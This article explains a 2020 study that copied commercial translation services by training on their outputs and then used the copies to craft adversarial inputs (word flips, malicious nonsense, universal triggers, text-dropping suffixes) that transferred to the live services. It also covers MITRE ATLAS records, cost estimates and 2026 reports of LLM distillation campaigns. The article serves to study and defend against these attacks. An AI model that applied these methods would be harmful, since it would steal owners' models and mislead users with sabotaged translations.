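# Imitation Attacks on Machine Translation Services: The Wallace, Stern and Song Study

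## The study, its terms and the MITRE record

An imitation attack copies a machine learning model by training another model on its outputs. To copy a translation service, the attacker submits many sentences and trains a new model on them and the returned translations until it translates much as the service does. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) attacked Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran this way. The owners of these three commercial services keep their models secret.

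Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, posted the paper as a preprint on 30 April 2020 and published it that November at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing by computer. They showed that an outsider who sees only a service's translations can build a copy of comparable quality, and that having the copy makes it easier to find inputs that the original translates badly. The copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a standard score for translations, and some of the inputs that caused errors in the copies also caused errors in the live services. The paper ends with a defense that lowers the quality of a copy somewhat more than that of the service.

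### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model describes what an attacker can see and do, and what the attacker wants. The target in this study is a black-box service, meaning that outsiders can query the model but cannot see its weights, architecture or training data. The attacker sends a sentence and gets back one translation, without the probabilities the model computes for every candidate word at each position of the output. Wallace and colleagues call the model behind the service the victim and the copy an imitation model. To build the copy, the attacker needs ordinary sentences in the source language and the computing power to train on them. The attacker does not need human translations, because the victim supplies the translations.

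One motive is money. A copy lets its owner avoid the service's fees and could become a rival product, while the victim's developers may have spent millions of dollars on data and research. Wallace, Stern and Song claim that companies already steal models, but the one case they cite is only loosely similar. In 2011 Google accused Microsoft of using browser toolbars to copy Google's search results for Bing, which Microsoft denied.

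The other motive is to cause errors. Translation systems had already done harm by accident. Police arrested a man after Facebook translated his Arabic post, which meant "good morning", as "attack them". In 2019 Google drew criticism for turning "sad" into "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China. An attacker would want to find such failures systematically. An input altered on purpose to make a model err is called an adversarial example.

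The efficient way to find adversarial examples uses gradients, which measure how much a model's output would shift if each word of the input changed slightly. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, which a black-box service hides. An attacker with an imitation model can compute gradients on that copy instead, use them to search for damaging inputs, and then try those inputs on the victim service. Among inputs that succeed on the copy, the transfer rate is the share that also succeed on the victim.

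A copy sold as a rival product only has to translate about as well as the victim, but one used for sabotage should also make mistakes where the victim does. Two equally good systems can make mistakes in different places, so Wallace and colleagues measured the copy's similarity to the victim as well as its translation quality, using BLEU for both.

### How BLEU works

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by counting the word sequences it shares with a reference translation, usually one made by a human. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and a system produces "the cat sat on a mat". Five of the output's six single words match the reference. Of its five two-word sequences, three match ("the cat", "cat sat", "sat on"). Two of the four three-word sequences match, and one of the three four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four fractions:

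$$100 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\times\tfrac{3}{5}\times\tfrac{2}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 53.7$$

A further factor lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference. Here the lengths are equal, so it has no effect.

The harmless change from "the" to "a" cuts this sentence's score almost in half, because the new word breaks every longer word sequence that includes it. BLEU measures overlap in wording, so a good translation in different words can score badly. Researchers reduce the problem by pooling the counts over a test set of many sentences before taking the mean. Scores still look low to a newcomer. The commercial services in the study, for example, scored around 30 on English-to-German news.

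Wallace and colleagues measure how similar the imitation model is to the victim by computing BLEU with the victim's output in place of the human reference. They call the result inter-system BLEU. A high value means that the models tend to choose the same words for the same input, whether or not those words are right.

### Stealing and distillation

Model stealing, also called model extraction, means building a working copy of a model from its responses to queries. Wallace, Stern and Song take the word "steal" from a 2016 study by Florian Tramèr and colleagues. Their training method comes from distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns from the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Developers routinely use distillation, for instance to make a small, fast translation model from a large one, and the teacher's owner normally consents or does the distillation.

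A developer who distills an in-house model has two things that a thief lacks. One is the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a German sentence the teacher gives "Haus" a probability of 0.6 and "Gebäude" 0.3. A student that sees these numbers can learn that both words are acceptable and which is better; its training reduces the KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. A thief sees only "Haus". The imitation model then has to treat the returned translation as if it were the one correct answer, and training minimizes

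$$L = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{copy}}(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\, x)$$

where $x$ is the submitted sentence and $y_t$ is the $t$-th word (strictly, word fragment) of the victim's translation. The loss is small when the copy gives high probability to each word the victim chose. In translation this handicap was known to be bearable. Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush had shown in 2016 that a student can learn well from a teacher's finished translations.

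The attacker also lacks the victim's training data, and in 2020 nobody knew how much that would matter for translation. An attacker will usually send out-of-domain queries, text of a different kind from what the victim trained on. The victim may give wildly wrong translations of such text, and the copy would learn from those too. Wallace and colleagues present the effect of missing training data as the gap in earlier work on distillation, which had already found that a mismatch between the teacher's architecture and the student's does little harm. Their simulations vary both the data and the architecture.

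Researchers had stolen simple classifiers as early as 2005, and by 2020 they had also stolen vision models, text classifiers and models that answer reading-comprehension questions. *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* (Krishna and Papernot, 2020) described the attack on models fine-tuned from BERT, a public language model that many developers used as a starting point, and reported that a copy could learn something even from random strings of words. A copy of a translation model has far more to get right, because it has to write a whole sentence rather than pick an answer out of a given passage, as a reading-comprehension model does.

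### Disclosure

Wallace and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to Google, Bing and Systran and shared their proposed defense with them. They deleted the data they had collected and the models they had trained on it. They also made the attacks "somewhat ludicrous" to avoid exposing failures that someone could readily exploit, and they caused no damage to real users. They used the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, as a guide. They published the attack code, so a reader repeating the second half of the study would have to rebuild the copies but not the search method. Google, one of the targets, had provided the computing power through a program for researchers.

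Wallace, Stern and Song concede that their work could embarrass the companies and help attackers in the short term. They defend it by comparing it with earlier studies that showed commercial translation systems were biased against women, which led to bad publicity and then better systems. The comparison is limited because a company can correct a biased translation once someone points it out, whereas a model can be copied because it answers queries at all. The ethics statement does not record any response from the companies.

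### The case study in MITRE ATLAS

Reference works for security staff soon included the study. MITRE is an American nonprofit that runs research centers for the government and maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. On 22 October 2020, it joined Microsoft and other organizations in releasing a counterpart for machine learning, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) attributed the release to a notable increase in attacks on commercial systems over four years and to a survey of 28 businesses, which found that most practitioners had yet to come to terms with the problem.

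The Berkeley study was added to the Matrix within weeks. MITRE's *Added Attack on MT case Study*, an early version of the entry, credits Wallace, Stern and Song with the research and Kenny Song with reporting it. According to the entry, the researchers gathered datasets and architectures similar to those of the services, queried a public application for sentence pairs, trained a substitute model on the pairs, and used it to construct adversarial examples that worked online. On its *Case Studies Page*, MITRE asked contributors for attacks on commercial systems in production, and the Berkeley study qualified because it targeted live services.

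According to Yee Wei Law of the University of South Australia, the partners renamed the Matrix in 2021, and it became MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) announced a move to monthly releases. The July 2026 release still includes the translation case as AML.CS0005, with a creation date of 18 November 2020. MITRE classes the case as an "Exercise", a category that also covers tests by companies' own security teams, and uses "Incident" for attacks by criminals or hostile users.

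The entry now has nine steps. Each pairs a tactic, the attacker's immediate goal, with a technique, the means of reaching it.

| Step | Tactic | Technique | MITRE's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) | The researchers used published papers to identify the services' datasets and architectures |
| 2 | Resource Development | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0002.000) | They gathered similar datasets |
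| 3 | Resource Development | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0002.001) | They gathered similar architectures |
| 4 | AI Model Access | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | They queried a public application and kept the sentence pairs |
| 5 | AI Attack Staging | Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001) | They trained a model on the pairs |
| 6 | Impact | AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004) | They showed that an adversary could steal a model and violate the owner's rights |
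| 7 | AI Attack Staging | Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002) | They used the copies to make adversarial examples that worked on the services |
| 8 | Impact | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | The examples caused flipped words, vulgar outputs and dropped sentences |
| 9 | Impact | Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Such errors can damage the company's reputation and users' trust |

Some of this is MITRE's interpretation. MITRE considers damaged trust a possible consequence, but nobody observed it in the study. The violation of intellectual property rights is also MITRE's legal interpretation, as Wallace, Stern and Song make no argument about what the law forbids.

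The choice of technique for the copying is also debatable. ATLAS has a separate entry, Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002), that describes the querying and training in the same words as Train Proxy via Replication. The two differ in purpose, since attackers use a proxy to prepare further attacks but extract a model to avoid paying per query. The Berkeley paper covers both purposes, but the record uses only the proxy entry. In the 2020 Matrix, MITRE instead distinguished the two by fidelity, using "extraction" for copies that closely matched the original and "replication" for weaker ones. By that standard the Berkeley copies look like extraction, yet the early entry lists them under replication.

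The use of "distillation" has continued to change. An ATLAS entry added in March 2026, on businesses that resell access to AI models, describes large-scale copying "via distillation" and does not suggest that the teacher model's owner consents. Recent documents about "distillation attacks" therefore describe what the 2020 paper called stealing.

### Where the record and the paper disagree

The first three steps in ATLAS do not match the paper's threat model. MITRE says the researchers identified the services' datasets and architectures from publications, but Wallace and colleagues write that they did not know the victims' architecture, settings or training data. They ran their simulations because a real attacker would not know these either. For English to German, they took their queries from WMT14, a public collection of sentences for translation research. They did not expect this to bias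 their results, because commercial services are not allowed to train on WMT14. They also checked whether the services had done so. A service trained on WMT14 would score suspiciously well on the collection's training sentences, but the services scored about the same on those as on its test sentences.

The early entry said only that the researchers used papers to gather "similar" datasets and architectures. That is fair for the architecture, since the copies used the Transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017. Later rewriting added the claim about identifying the targets' own data and design. This could mislead a defender into thinking that a company can stop the attack at its first step by publishing less about its models. The attacker in the paper starts without that information, so withholding it would change little.

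The other discrepancy concerns where the attacks worked. ATLAS reports flipped words, vulgar outputs and dropped sentences on the websites of Google and Systran. The authors measured dropped text only on Bing, because they had to check those results by hand and tried each of their two most laborious attacks on a single service. They note beside their examples that all three services were susceptible to all the attacks, so MITRE's sentence may well be true. But the paper gives no measurements of dropped sentences for Google or Systran, and MITRE's sentence omits Bing.

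AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats MITRE's summary in its entry on the case, including the references to Google and Systran. MITRE last edited its own entry in March 2025 and left both points unchanged.

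## Copying translation models: simulations, live services and later attempts

For every victim model, Wallace and colleagues chose sentences, collected the victim's translations and trained a new model on the pairs. They tried this on their own models before turning to Google, Bing and Systran. With their own models, they could control how much the copy differed from the original and measure how much each difference reduced the copy's performance.

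### Simulations with local models

The local victim models translated German into English and were trained on IWSLT 2014, a public dataset of TED talks. The main victim was a Transformer, in which every word of a sentence can directly influence how the model represents every other word. The other was a convolutional network, which combines neighboring words window by window.

Some copies learned from the victim's translations of the same German sentences the victim had trained on. Others learned from its translations of three times as many sentences, taken from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. Wallace and colleagues describe these as English sentences, presumably a slip, since the victim translates from German. They tested every model on further TED talks and on news, which was outside the victims' training domain.

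| Victim | Copy | Queries | BLEU, TED talks | BLEU, news | Inter-system BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | none | 34.6 | 19.8 | |
| Transformer | Transformer | TED talks | 34.4 | 19.9 | 69.7 |
| Transformer | Transformer | Parliament | 33.9 | 19.3 | 67.7 |
| Transformer | Convolutional | TED talks | 34.2 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| Transformer | Convolutional | Parliament | 33.8 | 18.9 | 63.2 |
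| Convolutional | none | none | 34.3 | 19.2 | |
| Convolutional | Transformer | TED talks | 34.2 | 19.3 | 69.7 |

On TED talks, the copy that matched its victim in both design and data scored 0.2 BLEU below it, and the copy that differed in both scored 0.8 below. The victims scored far lower on news than on TED talks, and the copies stayed within one BLEU point of them.

To judge the inter-system scores, Wallace and colleagues trained two Transformers on the same data with different random seeds, which set a model's starting weights, and the two scored 62.1 against each other. Every copy was closer than that to its victim, so training on a model's outputs produced a closer match than training on the same human translations. The most mismatched copy exceeded 62.1 by only 1.1 points, which could be chance, since there is only one figure for each setting. But its task was harder, because it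 shared neither design nor data with its victim, while the two Transformers shared both.

When both were trained on the same German sentences, a copy trained on machine translations also improved faster than its victim, which was trained on human translations. Wallace and colleagues, drawing on work by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, suggest that this is because machine translations are simpler. Human translators might render "es gibt" as "there is" in one talk, "we have" in another and "you find" in a third, so a model trained on their work has to spread its probability over all three. The victim in these simulations always picked the word it rated most probable, so it tended to translate a phrase in much the same way each time, which left the copy fewer variants to learn. The copy also learned the victim's mistakes as if they were correct.

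Out-of-domain queries made copying slower. Even with three times as many sentences, the Transformer trained on parliamentary text finished 0.5 BLEU below the one trained on TED talks. Earlier work on distillation had left this effect unknown, and it turned out to be small. But parliamentary proceedings are fluent, edited prose, and an attacker with messier text might need many more queries.

### Copies of Google, Bing and Systran

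In the live English-to-German tests, Wallace and colleagues sent each service the English side of WMT14, about 4.5 million sentences. They trained a large Transformer on each service's translations and tested the copies on news and TED talks.

| Service | News: service | News: copy | TED: service | TED: copy | Inter-system BLEU, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
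| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

The gaps are 0.5 or less on news and between 0.6 and 0.9 on TED talks, so the copies did slightly worse on text unlike their queries.

Wallace and colleagues also copied Google's translation from Nepali to English, a pair for which few human translations exist. The other two services either did not offer this pair or translated it poorly. Using about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and some two million from a web crawl, they built a copy that scored 22.0, compared with 22.1 for Google and 15.1 for the best public system. Its lead over public systems makes this the clearest case of a copy with commercial value.

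One sample sentence concerns the photon, "an extraordinarily banal boson". Systran translated "boson" as "Sohn", the German for "son", and misspelled "Photon" as "Foton". The copy of Systran made both mistakes. The copy of Google's system reproduced Google's translation except for two words, both changed from "dem" to "das".

### What the scores establish

BLEU counts only shared wording, so two systems with equal scores may not produce translations that readers find equally good. Writing "Sohn" for "Boson" lowers the score about as much as choosing a harmless synonym, so a copy could make more serious errors than its victim and still match its score. Wallace and colleagues did not ask human judges to compare the live services with their copies.

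The inter-system scores help, because a copy that uses mostly the same words as its victim is less likely to be worse in ways that BLEU misses. But the baseline of 62.1 comes from small models translating in the other direction, and no comparable figure exists for the live services. Two independently built commercial systems might also agree closely when translating news.

Another doubt is that the services may have trained on WMT14, the source of the queries. If so, they might have translated the queries unusually well, giving the copies better examples to learn from than an attacker could normally expect. As evidence against this, Wallace and colleagues point to the services' similar scores on WMT14's training and test sentences.

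That check would catch a service that had memorized the human translations, but it is less likely to catch one trained on them as part of a far larger body of text, because they might barely affect its score. WMT14 comes partly from parliamentary proceedings and web pages, which a company could also have collected elsewhere. The training and test sentences are also different kinds of text, so similar scores on the two are hard to interpret.

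The Nepali result is better evidence against the objection. Its queries did not come from WMT14, and the copy still came within 0.1 points of Google. In the simulations, a complete change of domain lowered the score by half a point, which also suggests that any advantage from familiar queries was small.

### The cost of the data

Wallace and colleagues estimated what an attacker would have paid in 2020 for the English-to-German data from one service. The English sentences came to 640,654,771 characters. Google gave the first 500,000 characters free and charged \$20 per million after that:

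$$(640{,}654{,}771 - 500{,}000) \times \frac{\$20}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$12{,}803$$

Bing sold a \$6,000 monthly subscription for up to a billion characters, which would have covered the whole set. The researchers found no published prices for Systran.

The cheaper method was to scrape a service's free public translation page. At an assumed five seconds per query, 4,468,840 sentences take about 6,207 machine hours. The cheapest machine on Amazon's cloud cost \$0.0016 an hour, so the total was about \$10. A single machine would have needed more than eight months, but an attacker could rent many at once for the same total.

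The \$10 estimate assumes that a free translation page will answer millions of automated requests. Many such pages did not limit these requests in 2020. The official prices are a safer guide because anyone could have paid them, and they were still small compared with the cost of building a translation system. Both figures leave out the cost of training the copy.

### Copies that outperform their victims

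In *Student Surpasses Teacher*, Xu, He and colleagues (2021) extended the Berkeley attack to the case of a company that needs translations of only one kind of text and so does not have to match a service on everything. They sent Google and Bing two million German sentences from legal texts and 579,000 from the Koran. They trained copies on the English translations, then scored the copies and the services against human translations of other sentences from the same sources.

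| Text | Google | Copy of Google | Bing | Copy of Bing | Copy of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 30.43 | 31.99 | 34.22 | 35.45 | 34.94 |
| Koran | 14.31 | 14.63 | 13.24 | 13.71 | 15.25 |

Every copy beat the service or services it learned from. Xu and colleagues attribute this to domain adaptation, or fitting a model to the kind of text it will handle. A public service has to translate all kinds of text, while each copy was trained only on German legal text or only on the Koran. To train the combined copies, they pooled both services' translations, so each sentence appeared once with Google's version and once with Bing's. Pooling helps when the services make different mistakes. On legal text, Google was much weaker than Bing, and adding its translations produced a worse copy than using Bing's alone.

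They connect the attack to a known result on domain adaptation, which bounds the copy's error:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{copy}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{victim}} + 2d + m$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{copy}}$ is the copy's error on the new kind of text, and $\varepsilon_{\text{victim}}$ is the victim's error on the kind of text it was built for. The term $d$ measures how much the two kinds of text differ, and $m$ measures how much the copy and the victim disagree. Training on the victim's outputs reduces $m$. The bound limits the copy's error but cannot explain why a copy would beat its victim, so that claim rests on the experiments.

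Xu and colleagues started their live copies from mBART, a public model already trained on text in many languages, because it had worked better in early trials. This gave the copies an advantage that did not come from the victims. In the local simulations, which used ordinary Transformers, the copies beat their victims by 0.5 and 1.2 points on legal text. On the Koran, one copy beat its victim by 0.2 points and the other scored 10.30 against its victim's 10.33, although Xu and colleagues write that all their copies outperformed the victims. A model trained on human translations of legal text scored 38.52 in the same simulations, far above the best copy's 25.74.

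However, Xu and colleagues estimated that having people translate the legal sentences would cost \$1.6 million, more than 150 times the \$10,218 for querying both services. The gains were much larger outside translation. In classifying the sentiment of financial texts, Google's service was right 68 percent of the time and IBM's 59 percent, while a copy of both was right 90 percent of the time.

Xu and colleagues say their work differs from the Berkeley study because they did not query victims with the victims' own training data. Some of the 2020 simulations did query victims this way, but the ones with parliamentary text did not, and Wallace and colleagues had no access to the services' training data. Xu and colleagues' real innovation was to judge the copies on the attacker's kind of text.

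### Copying language models

Large language models can translate, write programs and answer questions, so copying everything they do is a much bigger job than copying a translator. In *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to copy one skill at a time. They cite the Berkeley paper among earlier imitation attacks and follow the same basic procedure. They mainly targeted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and built their best copies from CodeT5, a public model with 220 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

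They used about 2,000 queries for writing code from a description, 10,000 for translating code from Java to C#, and 8,000 for summarizing code. They scored the two tasks that produce code with CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares the structure of programs. The copy scored 24.84 on writing code, compared with the victim's 27.51, and 72.19 on translation, compared with the victim's 69.15.

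An attacker can change how a language model answers by changing the request. When Li and colleagues included worked examples in their translation queries, the copy scored 72.19, compared with 36.31 without them. They also used a parser, which checks grammar, to discard answers that were not valid code. For translation, they discarded 20% to 30% of the answers, depending on how they asked.

The copy scored 17.72 on summaries and the victim 12.90, but this gap is poor evidence that the copy was better, because the reference summaries were very short. For one function the reference was "Patch a resource", and the victim lost points for giving a fuller description. Li and colleagues report that their copies beat the victim by 10.33 percent on average, but that advantage disappears when the summaries are excluded. CodeBLEU is also limited because it does not check whether the code works.

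Wallace and Song returned to the subject in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), with a less encouraging result for attackers. The team trained public language models on ChatGPT's answers, most of which they took from conversations that users had posted online rather than by querying the service. Paid raters judged about 70 percent of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

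Tests of knowledge gave different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31 and a public model with 13 billion parameters scored 20. Training on the broad collection of conversations lowered the public model's score to 15. It had learned ChatGPT's manner, including its confident tone and its habit of answering in lists, and the raters often missed its errors. But when Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 questions and answers resembling the test, its score rose to 27.

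"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" cites the Berkeley study as one source of the idea of imitation and explains what had changed since. In 2020 attackers trained a copy from scratch, and the victim's main advantage was its private training data. ChatGPT was also built on a stronger base model than any the public could download, and training on a modest set of its answers could not close that gap. Imitation did work well on narrow tasks, which is consistent with the translation study, where millions of examples all taught the same skill.

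Gudibande and colleagues left open whether better methods would change the result. They had trained only on finished answers. They noted that an attacker might instead use the victim to judge the copy's answers during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

### Company reports from 2026

By 2026 AI companies were reporting attempts of that kind. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of training on answers from its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning behind completed answers. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic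 to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Other developers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to collect outputs from American models (Taipei Times, 2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered distillation. According to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*, one campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini model reveal its reasoning.

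The reported numbers then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, included cases the company had disrupted since December 2025. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports 151 million exchanges in a single operation by Alibaba.

These are accusations by competitors, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation by industry partners. It also used the February announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The number of exchanges measures how much a company collected, but not how much its model improved.

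*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a researcher's Interconnects post responding to the February announcement, estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or word fragments. That is probably hundreds of times as much text as Wallace and colleagues collected from any one service. The post calls this amount substantial for the later stages of training but DeepSeek's share negligible. It adds that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and that reinforcement learning requires a model to practice on its own outputs, which nobody can copy from a competitor.

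Neither Anthropic's February announcement nor the Interconnects response cites the Berkeley study. The campaigns resemble it in method, since the companies allegedly queried a closed model and trained on its answers, but the companies wanted to improve general models they already had. They also sought the reasoning behind the answers, which a translation service does not provide.

Anthropic has measured how much that reasoning helps a copied model. It published *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) in October, and 许 (2026) reported the test for a Chinese financial news site in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A model trained on only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent.

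## Adversarial inputs moved from the copies to the live services

A translation service returns only a finished translation, so damaging inputs are hard to find by trial and error. If an attacker swaps one word and the translation stays the same, the attacker can't tell whether the swap brought the desired error any closer. With a copy, the attacker can tell from the gradients, so Wallace and colleagues ran the whole search on their copies and sent only the finished inputs to the services.

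### How the search works

A translation model splits a sentence into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker defines a loss, a number that falls as the copy's output approaches the desired error, and looks for token swaps that reduce it.

Testing every swap would be slow. The English-to-German copies had a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, so a 20-token sentence allows about 655,000 single swaps, and each test means running the model. The gradient gives a rough estimate for all of them at once. If $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $\mathbf{e}'$ is the embedding of a possible replacement, then

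$$L_{\text{after}} \approx L_{\text{before}} + (\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e}_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} L$$

The current token $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the same for every candidate, so the search can ignore it and rank the candidates by a simpler score, where lower is better:

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{e}') = \mathbf{e}'^{\top}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} L$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient at some position were (2, −1). Candidates with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) would score 2, −1 and −3, so the search would try the third first. If the current token's embedding were (1, 1), its score would be 1, and swapping in the third candidate would lower the loss by an estimated 4.

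The estimate is reliable only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Wallace and colleagues therefore ran the copy on the 50 best-scoring candidates for each position, measured the true loss, and made the swap that gave the lowest loss. For a 20-token sentence, this takes 1,000 runs instead of 655,000. They then computed new gradients for the altered sentence and repeated the process. Checking at least 10 candidates was critical for strong results.

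### Four kinds of attack

Wallace and colleagues used this search for four kinds of attack, each with its own loss and starting text. Their printed examples worked on the live services in April 2020.

A targeted flip changes one chosen word of the translation into another. The search minimizes the negative log probability of the wrong word at the position where the copy puts the right one, and stops when the wrong word appears. Google correctly translated "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!" into German. When the researchers changed 100 to 102, Google gave the temperature as 22°C, or 72°F.

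In a malicious nonsense attack, the attacker garbles the input while keeping its translation the same. The attacker starts with a threat or an insult, records the copy's translation, and swaps tokens in the input for as long as that translation stays the same. The loss is the negative log probability of the original translation. Google translated a garbled line ending in "tobobombier the Laaand" as "Ich werde das Land bombardieren", or "I will bomb the country".

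Universal attacks use a single phrase that works on almost any sentence. The search starts by adding seven random tokens to the end of many sentences, and averages the gradients over a batch so that each token swap helps across the batch.

The untargeted universal trigger is meant to change the translation as much as possible, so its loss rises with the probability of the original translation. For Systran, the search found "Siehe", German for "see", repeated seven times. When the researchers added it to "I heard machine translation is now superhuman", Systran produced a rambling German sentence about manuscripts.

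The loss for the universal suffix dropper falls as the original translation becomes more probable, which favors phrases that leave no trace in the output. The phrase for Bing began "kostenfrei übrigens categories", and text placed after it usually disappeared too. In one example, Bing translated two statements about Donald Trump into German but omitted both the phrase and the words "the secret code is HX532".

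### Results on the live services

Wallace and colleagues tested flips and nonsense on 200 English news sentences whose German translations contained a word with a listed antonym. For each flip, they tried to change that word in the translation to its antonym. They did not let the search add the antonym's English translation or its synonyms to the input, because the antonym would then have been a correct translation.

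| Attack | Service | Worked on the copy | Tokens changed | Transfer rate | Worked on both, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Targeted flip | Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Targeted flip | Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Malicious nonsense | Google | 88.0% | 34.3% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Malicious nonsense | Bing | 90.5% | 29.2% | 14.5% | 13% |
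| Malicious nonsense | Systran | 91.0% | 37.4% | 11.0% | 10% |

Transfer rates count only inputs that worked on the copy, so flips aimed at Google succeeded on about 19 percent of all the sentences (0.875 × 0.22). An attacker who needed an error in one particular sentence would usually fail, but one who would accept an error in any sentence could prepare many inputs on the copy and try them all on Google.

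Adversarial inputs did not clearly transfer better from closer copies. The copy of Systran matched its victim's wording most closely and the copy of Google least, yet nonsense inputs transferred most often to Google. Three services are too few to settle the question, and some of the differences amount to only a few sentences.

The flip rates may also include some correct translations. Changing one token in ten can change what a sentence means, and Wallace and colleagues do not report checking whether the altered sentences kept their meaning. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) argues more broadly that existing test settings for targeted attacks can give unreliable results. For the nonsense inputs, Wallace and colleagues started from ordinary news sentences instead of threats. Those rates show how often the translation stayed the same after the input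 was garbled, which is not quite the same as how often a service would produce something offensive.

Wallace, Stern and Song tested the universal trigger on Systran with the same 200 sentences, using BLEU to compare the service's translations before and after adding the phrase. The score was 5.46, so almost nothing of the original translations remained. Two strings of seven random tokens gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8. The scoring did not penalize extra text, so Systran could have scored 100 by translating each sentence as before and adding a translation of "Siehe". The effect is large, but random strings are an imperfect comparison for one word repeated seven times, because repetition alone may account for part of the damage.

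The researchers tested one suffix-dropper phrase on one service, Bing, placing it between ten harmless openings, such as a sentence about tennis, and ten endings, such as "i hid the gun". Bing dropped the phrase and the ending, or replaced them with punctuation, in 76 of the 100 combinations. The researchers give no figure for random phrases in this test.

### How much the copy helped

To test whether an attacker needs a copy, Wallace and colleagues trained another model with the same architecture as the copies on WMT14, the public collection that had supplied their English queries. This model learned from WMT14's human translations instead of Google's. Attacks built on it transferred to Google 8.8 percent of the time, which they describe as about half the rate for the copy.

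Wallace, Stern and Song do not say which attack they used. The figure is half of the 17.5 percent for nonsense, so nonsense is more likely. If they started from a similar number of successful attacks, the comparison is between roughly 15 successes and 31. The copy probably helped, but by how much is uncertain.

The control also shows that an attacker could cause some errors in Google's translations without first collecting any of those translations. Using a copy made success more likely, but building it took millions of queries. Wallace and colleagues report no such control for the trigger or the suffix dropper, so it is unclear whether those phrases depended on a copy. The printed examples don't settle this either. The researchers chose them by hand, so they show that the errors were possible but not that they were common.

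### The MITRE study of 2022

Researchers at MITRE, the organization behind ATLAS, later found much less transfer. In *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (2022), Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues attacked eight publicly available systems that translate English into German, Czech or Chinese. Three of the eight came from a single multilingual model.

For each of 1,418 news sentences, they generated up to 1,000 paraphrases from a large database and ran them through one of the systems. They kept the paraphrase that best combined a small change in the English with a large change in the translation. This method did not use gradients or trained copies. In one case, replacing "a" with "most" in "Prince Harry detonated a recently detected mine in Angola" produced German that means "Prince Harry last detonated in Angola". They then tested each system's altered sentences on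 the other seven systems, for a total of 56 transfer tests.

Their criterion for success compares the damage to the translation with the change to the input:

$$S = 1 + d_{\text{target}} - d_{\text{source}}$$

Here $d_{\text{target}}$ is the relative drop in the translation's score against a human reference, and $d_{\text{source}}$ is the loss of similarity between the original and altered English. An attack succeeds if $S$ is above 1. Suppose the edits reduce the similarity by 7 percent and the translation's score falls from 60 to 57, a drop of 5 percent. Then $S$ is 0.98 and the attack fails, although the translation got worse. Both measurements use chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. Merkhofer and colleagues rescaled chrF so that a point would mean about the same in each language.

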